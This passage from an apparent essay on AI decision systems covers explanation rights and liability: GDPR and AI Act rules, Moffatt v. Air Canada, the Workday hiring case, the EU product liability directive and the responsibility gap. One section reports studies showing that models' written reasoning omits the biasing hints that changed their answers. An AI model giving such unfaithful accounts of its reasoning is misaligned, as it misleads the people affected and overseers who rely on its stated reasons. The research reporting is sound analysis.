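| GDPR | A solely automated decision with serious effects | Which data the company used, and how | Yes, at least for decisions based on a contract or consent |
| EU AI Act | A decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No separate right |
| Colorado | An output that materially influences a decision | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days | Yes, if commercially reasonable |
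| California | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | How the system worked in their case | An appeal, if offered in place of an opt-out |
| UK | No meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Yes |

If a person actually reviews a decision and signs it off, the decision can fall outside the Californian and British rules. Human sign-off makes much less difference in Colorado.

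### Reasons written by the model

A model can write a page of reasons at almost no cost, so deployers will be tempted to send them to the people they refuse. Whether the reasons are enough depends on what the person needs. Reasons can show that a decision fits the criterion, and the person can check them against the rule and the facts. They can also show what caused the decision, which someone who suspects discrimination needs to know.

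*Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* (Pasquale and Malgieri, 2024) argues that agencies should not justify benefits decisions with machine-written reasons. Its hypothetical example is a system that scores disability claims by their similarity to past successful ones and becomes too complex for anyone to explain. The agency then has a language model, trained on past rulings, write a justification for each score.

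They accept that better models might invent fewer facts and show less bias. Their main objection is that the written reasons would still have no connection to the system's grounds for its decision. A claimant could refute every sentence without addressing the actual cause of the refusal. Like the judge in the Québec case, they also see writing reasons as part of deciding, and they think a ready-made draft cuts that process short. They would let automated scoring grant urgent and obvious claims without written reasons, but never deny a plausible one.

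Part of their argument depends on the claim that a system that predicts the next word can't apply law to facts. That claim now looks too strong, because GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs of Posner and Saran's car-accident case. But the main objection doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, because a model can reach the right answer and still produce a false explanation of how it got there.

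In a decision oracle, the same model decides and writes the reasons. Reasons written before the verdict can influence it, because the model computes the verdict from text that includes them, but reasons written afterwards can't. Callers should therefore ask for the reasons first, though this doesn't guarantee that the reasons are complete.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions in which the right answer was always option A, then asked new ones. The models chose A more often and made more mistakes. In another test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points. In both tests, the models' written reasoning supported the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern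 or the suggestion.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested newer models that reason at length before answering. The researchers added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Today's models may do better or worse, but a deployer has no grounds for assuming that a model's stated reasons are complete.

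An explanation that looks sound doesn't show the affected person why the model gave its answer. Bartoletti and colleagues found few logical errors in GPT-5's explanations, so its reasons usually supported its answers, but those reasons may not have produced the answers.

The law firm Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) argues that people, like AI models, can't fully explain their decisions. A loan officer may not know how much her view of the economy influenced a refusal. American credit law allows for this by requiring only the specific main reasons. On this view, a model that can supply its main reasons explains its decisions as well as a person does.

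People's explanations of their own choices can leave out what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none gave position as a reason. Models that favour one of two answers because of its position make a very similar mistake.

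But Debevoise also writes that a model's account of why it gave an answer is almost certainly inaccurate. If so, the model can't be trusted to name its main reasons, and anyone comparing it with the loan officer needs another way to find them. The officer can also be questioned under oath, and her employer can discipline her for giving a false reason.

A model has a different advantage because the deployer can rerun the same case with one fact changed. Suppose the insurer runs the organiser's claim 20 times and the model refuses it 19 times. When the insurer moves the announcement to the afternoon after the city's order, the model refuses the claim in 2 of 20 runs. When the insurer changes only the organiser's home address, the model refuses it in 18. The timing clearly drove the refusal, and the address had no large effect, though 20 runs could easily miss a small one.

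These reruns give the organiser the kind of information the EU court suggested, and they don't depend on the model's explanation of its decision. They could also help a human reviewer in Colorado identify the main factors. But the insurer chooses which facts to change. An organiser who suspects that a foreign-sounding name caused the refusal would have to persuade the insurer, a regulator or a court to test the name, because it is unlikely to appear in the model's written reasons.

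## Who is liable for a wrong decision

An explanation may prove that a refusal was wrong, but the organiser still has to recover the money from somebody. Suppose the city cancelled the concert at six in the evening and the organiser announced it at nine, so the claim is valid. The model mixes up the two times and returns "refuse", and the claims program sends the refusal letter. An outside software company, the *system builder*, wrote that program for the insurer and connected it to a provider's model.

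| | What could it have done to prevent the error? | Did it know of the use? | Can it pay €20,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Train a model that makes fewer mistakes about times | Probably not | Yes, but its contract may limit what it owes |
| System builder | Compare the two times in ordinary code | Yes | Perhaps not, if it is small |
| Insurer | Test the program on old claims, or have a handler read every refusal | Yes | Yes |
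| Organiser | Point out the two times in the claim letter | Only if somebody disclosed it | It bears the loss until somebody else pays |

The insurer knew the model was in use, could have caught the error and can certainly pay. It also has a contract with the organiser, so it owes the money however carefully it chose and tested the model, and the organiser doesn't have to prove anything about AI.

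Liability is harder to establish when the affected person has no contract with the deployer, or when the deployer can't pay and the person has to claim against the deployer's suppliers.

### The deployer and its own system

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline denied responsibility for its chatbot's answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page on the site, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week of the first booking, but the airline refused the reduction.

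The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and awarded Moffatt $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

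The decision is weak as a precedent. In an email discussion, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024), the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The chatbot only gave advice, and it may not have been a language model, since Air Canada didn't explain how it worked. But the same reasoning should apply to a decision oracle, where the deployer's own program acts on the answer.

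A better-prepared company might do better than Air Canada did. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal never decided whether those terms would have protected the airline. The tribunal also had no test results to consider. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a deployer that had measured its error rates and audited its decisions would have a stronger defence. This defence wouldn't help the concert insurer, which must pay a valid claim however careful it was.

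### A vendor as the employer's agent

Job applicants usually have no contract with the employer that rejects them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. He says they all rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, as Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*. American law against discrimination at work applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer.

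The court rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In July 2024 the court allowed the theory that Workday was an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated the rejection of applicants to its software. Judge Rita Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet program to filter out everyone over forty, where the program's maker would not be liable. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed, but he can still argue that the software disadvantages protected groups in practice.

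The case is still pending. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people with age-discrimination claims to sue as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. The judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

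Workday argues that employers made all the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants report rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak because most job applications fail anywhere, and it does not show whether they failed more often when the features were on. The argument about missing scores is more serious, and a record of each decision would settle it.

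Chang proposes that liability should depend on how much weight the software's output carries in the decision. A vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before anyone reads their files, or if recruiters almost never override its recommendations. A vendor that only supplies a searchable database is not an agent. An agent normally acts under the employer's control, but employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang replies that a right to control is enough even if nobody uses it, and that employers can change the settings, override results or end the contract.

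Chang also counts Lin's order, California's 2025 employment regulations and the plaintiffs' complaint as independent sources that support this view. They are hardly independent, since the regulations closely follow the language of the earlier order and the complaint is one side's argument. The regulations have legal force in California, though, and define an agent as anyone who carries out an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including through an automated system.

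Other plaintiffs have avoided the question of agency. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, job applicants are using laws on credit and background reports to sue a company that recommends candidates to recruiters.

Suing the vendor doesn't release the employer from liability. Since 1 October 2026, a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

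### The provider of a general-purpose model

Workday sells its features for hiring, so it knows what employers use them for. The provider of a general-purpose model is further from the decision. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about him, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Chang emphasises that the journalist chose the prompt, read the answer and realised within about ninety minutes that it was false, so a person still made the decision.

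A program may act on a decision oracle's answer before anyone reads it. But the deployer or the system builder chose that arrangement, so Chang's test would normally make one of them responsible. A provider that marketed its model as a tool for deciding claims would be much more like Workday. A company that only publishes a model's weights is the least likely to be liable under this test, because no employer has delegated anything to it.

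### The EU's product liability directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including software that customers reach over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Under the directive, an injured person doesn't need to prove negligence or agency. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the same name.

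The injured person has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Three rules make this easier to prove for AI:

- If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.
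- A company that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

The company can still try to rebut the presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence.

Suppose a private clinic builds a program that renews prescriptions, and the program wrongly renews a drug that injures a patient. The clinic counts as a manufacturer even though it built the program for its own use. The model's provider may also be liable if the model was a defective component. But the provider has a defence if the fault lies in the program's design or in the clinic's instructions, so it would presumably blame the prompt, the missing evidence or the lack of a check. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount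 from either.

The directive covers few of the losses that decision oracles typically cause.

| Wrong verdict | Main loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A program renews a drug that injures a patient | Medical costs and lost income | Yes |
| A program deletes someone's private photographs as illegal | The photographs, if there is no copy | Yes |
| An insurer's program refuses a valid claim | €20,000 | No |
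| A screening tool rejects an applicant because of age | A fair chance at the job | No |
| An escrow oracle pays the wrong party | The payment | No |

Under the directive, purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't by themselves give rise to a claim. Companies can't claim, and nobody can claim for property used only for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about financial loss caused by AI agents, which can lose a customer's money without injuring anyone, and reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear the losses its agent causes. The directive doesn't affect claims under other laws, so the concert organiser can still sue under the policy.

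The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so a company might also argue that its software worked and merely produced a wrong statement. This argument seems stronger for a chatbot whose user reads the answer than for a program that acts on the model's answer, because the directive's preamble recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution".

People also need national laws, since a directive doesn't normally let them sue a company directly. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs by July 2026, and twelve other countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU product liability directive*. Products placed on the market before the deadline stay under the old rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. But a new claims program built on an older model would fall under the new rules as a product in its own right.

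The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants a new approach. Members of the Parliament disagree over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

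### Turning a general-purpose model to a high-risk use

The AI Act determines which organization has to make a high-risk system safe, but it doesn't provide compensation. Suppose a European benefits agency uses a general-purpose model in its own program to assess who is eligible. This is a high-risk use, so the agency takes on the duties of a provider. It has to manage the risks, document the system, keep logs, design it for human oversight and have it assessed before use. If the agency instead buys a product sold for this purpose, the product's builder has these duties and the agency has the lighter ones of a deployer.

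A company that turns an existing system, such as a chatbot, to a high-risk use takes on these duties under Article 25. The original provider must then cooperate and give the company the information and technical access it reasonably needs, unless the provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 53 separately requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them.

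These rules make it easier to claim for injury, because under the product liability directive a court presumes that a product is defective if it doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. But the duties for high-risk uses like this one don't apply until 2 December 2027.

### How contracts move the loss

Providers limit what customers may do with their models through usage policies. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as insurance, employment and credit. For consumer-facing uses, Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required customers to have a qualified professional review such decisions and to disclose the use of AI. An insurer that lets a model refuse claims without human review would break both policies. The provider could then end the service and would have a good defence if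 the insurer sued.

The organiser never agreed to the usage policy, so the policy doesn't limit the organiser's rights. The policy might not release the provider from its duty to cooperate under the AI Act either, because it allows high-stakes decisions as long as a person reviews them. Under the product liability directive, a warning can't make an unsafe product safe, and a contract can't limit what the company owes an injured person.

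Between companies, disclaimers and liability caps matter more. In a *disclaimer*, the provider states that it doesn't guarantee correct answers. A *liability cap* limits what the provider pays if it is at fault anyway, and many software contracts set the limit at one year's fees. At half a cent per verdict, roughly the cost of UMA's bot, the insurer would pay the provider $50 a year for 10,000 verdicts. If the model wrongly approved a €20,000 claim and the insurer couldn't get the money back from the organiser, a cap of one year's fees would leave the insurer with almost the whole loss.

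An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. Workday negotiates indemnities with its customers. Chang argues from this that making vendors liable wouldn't ruin the industry, because vendors and employers can divide the cost by contract. Dividing the cost this way works best when both sides can negotiate, since a small employer that has to accept standard terms may end up paying for the vendor's mistakes. An indemnity also protects the other party only to the extent that the company that gave it can pay.

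The insurer or the builder can buy liability insurance of its own. Liability insurers can usually cover rare errors cheaply because few customers make them in the same year, but customers that share a model can all fail at once. Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, the liability insurer can expect about ten claims. If all the deployers use the same model and the only danger is a faulty update, the liability insurer will most likely face no claims, but it has a 1 per cent chance of facing 1,000 at once. The average is the same, but the liability insurer needs far more money in reserve, so it may charge more, cap its cover or exclude AI errors.

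### A decentralised oracle

A network like GenLayer may have no single deployer to sue. Suppose a client refuses to pay an AI agent's owner $500 for a translation, and five validators, each running a different model, wrongly decide that a chapter is missing. The money goes back to the client, and once the appeal period ends, nobody can reverse the transfer.

The client is the simplest party to sue. A court can't undo the transfer on the ledger, but it can order the client to pay another $500. But the owner must first identify the client, which may be impossible if the client used an anonymous account. The two may also have agreed to accept the network's verdict as final, and courts often enforce agreements to be bound by an outside expert's decision.

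Suing the validators raises a problem of causation, because courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If the vote was three to two, each validator in the majority can be said to have caused the result, since changing any one of those votes would have reversed it. If all five voted the wrong way, no validator could have changed the result alone. The test therefore works worst when the models share an error, as they often do. Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable together, but the owner would still have to show that running a reputable model was careless.

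The people who govern the network might also be liable. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, users who lost money in a theft sued the people behind a lending platform with no company in charge. In 2023 a federal court in California let a negligence claim proceed on the theory that holders of the platform's governance tokens were partners, who can each be liable for all of the partnership's debts. The ruling came early in the case and concerned poor security, so it isn't clear that it would extend to a wrong verdict.

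The developer who wrote the escrow contract resembles the system builder in the concert example. The developer chose what evidence the validators would see, how many had to agree and how long the parties had to appeal. If the missing chapter was in a file that the contract never fetched, the developer's choice of evidence caused the error more directly than any model did.

A network could avoid some of these disputes by setting up a compensation fund. If each verdict involved $500 and 2 per cent were wrong, a fee of $10 per case would cover the losses, but not the fund's running costs. Someone would still have to determine which verdicts were wrong.

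### The responsibility gap

The insurer can owe the organiser €20,000 even if nobody deserves blame, but philosophers have mostly asked about blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. People are normally responsible only for what they can foresee and control. The makers and users of a learning machine can't predict what it will do in a particular case, so it seems unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine is pointless.

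The concert example fits this argument only in part. Nobody at the insurer could have predicted that the model would misread this particular claim, but with the error rates used earlier, a model that handles 10,000 claims a year wrongly refuses about 190 valid ones. The insurer chose whether to measure those rates. If it had, it would have known to expect these errors and could have had a handler read all 590 refusals for €29,500, at €50 each. The gap is more plausible if the provider replaced the model without notice and the errors began before any audit could detect them.

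Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can become a *moral crumple zone*. They take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Suppose a claims handler had to approve 200 refusals a day from the model's summaries, and the organiser's summary left out the time of the city's order. Dismissing the handler would be unfair and wouldn't fix the program. By contrast, the arbitrator in *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* could have looked up the false citations before signing.

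A common reply to Matthias, a version of which Walton (2026) develops in *The Decision No One Authored*, is that whoever chose to delegate the decision remains responsible for it. A recruiter uses a model that ranks applicants by their similarity to past "high performers". She can override the ranking, and the company can name her as the decision-maker. But she never considered whether the company's idea of a high performer was a good one, and perhaps nobody else did. Walton thinks that control over the result isn't enough and that some person or institution must exercise judgement about five things: the system's aims, the standard its output must meet, how to check that output, whether to act on it, and the final form of the decision.

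For the concert claim, this places responsibility on the managers who let refusals go out without a proper check and the builder who had a model compare the times, rather than on the handler. It is a better answer than Matthias's, because the decision to use an unpredictable system was itself predictable and under their control. It is less useful when a dozen people each made a small and reasonable choice. Blaming any one of them might be unfair, but the insurer saved money by automating its claims and can fairly be made to pay for the errors.

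Walton warns that when nobody accepts responsibility, it falls on whoever is least able to refuse it. The financial loss can fall the same way. An organiser with a €20,000 claim can probably find a lawyer, but one with a €600 claim may give up. Moffatt recovered $650.88 without a lawyer, through a tribunal that charged $125 in fees and made the airline repay them.
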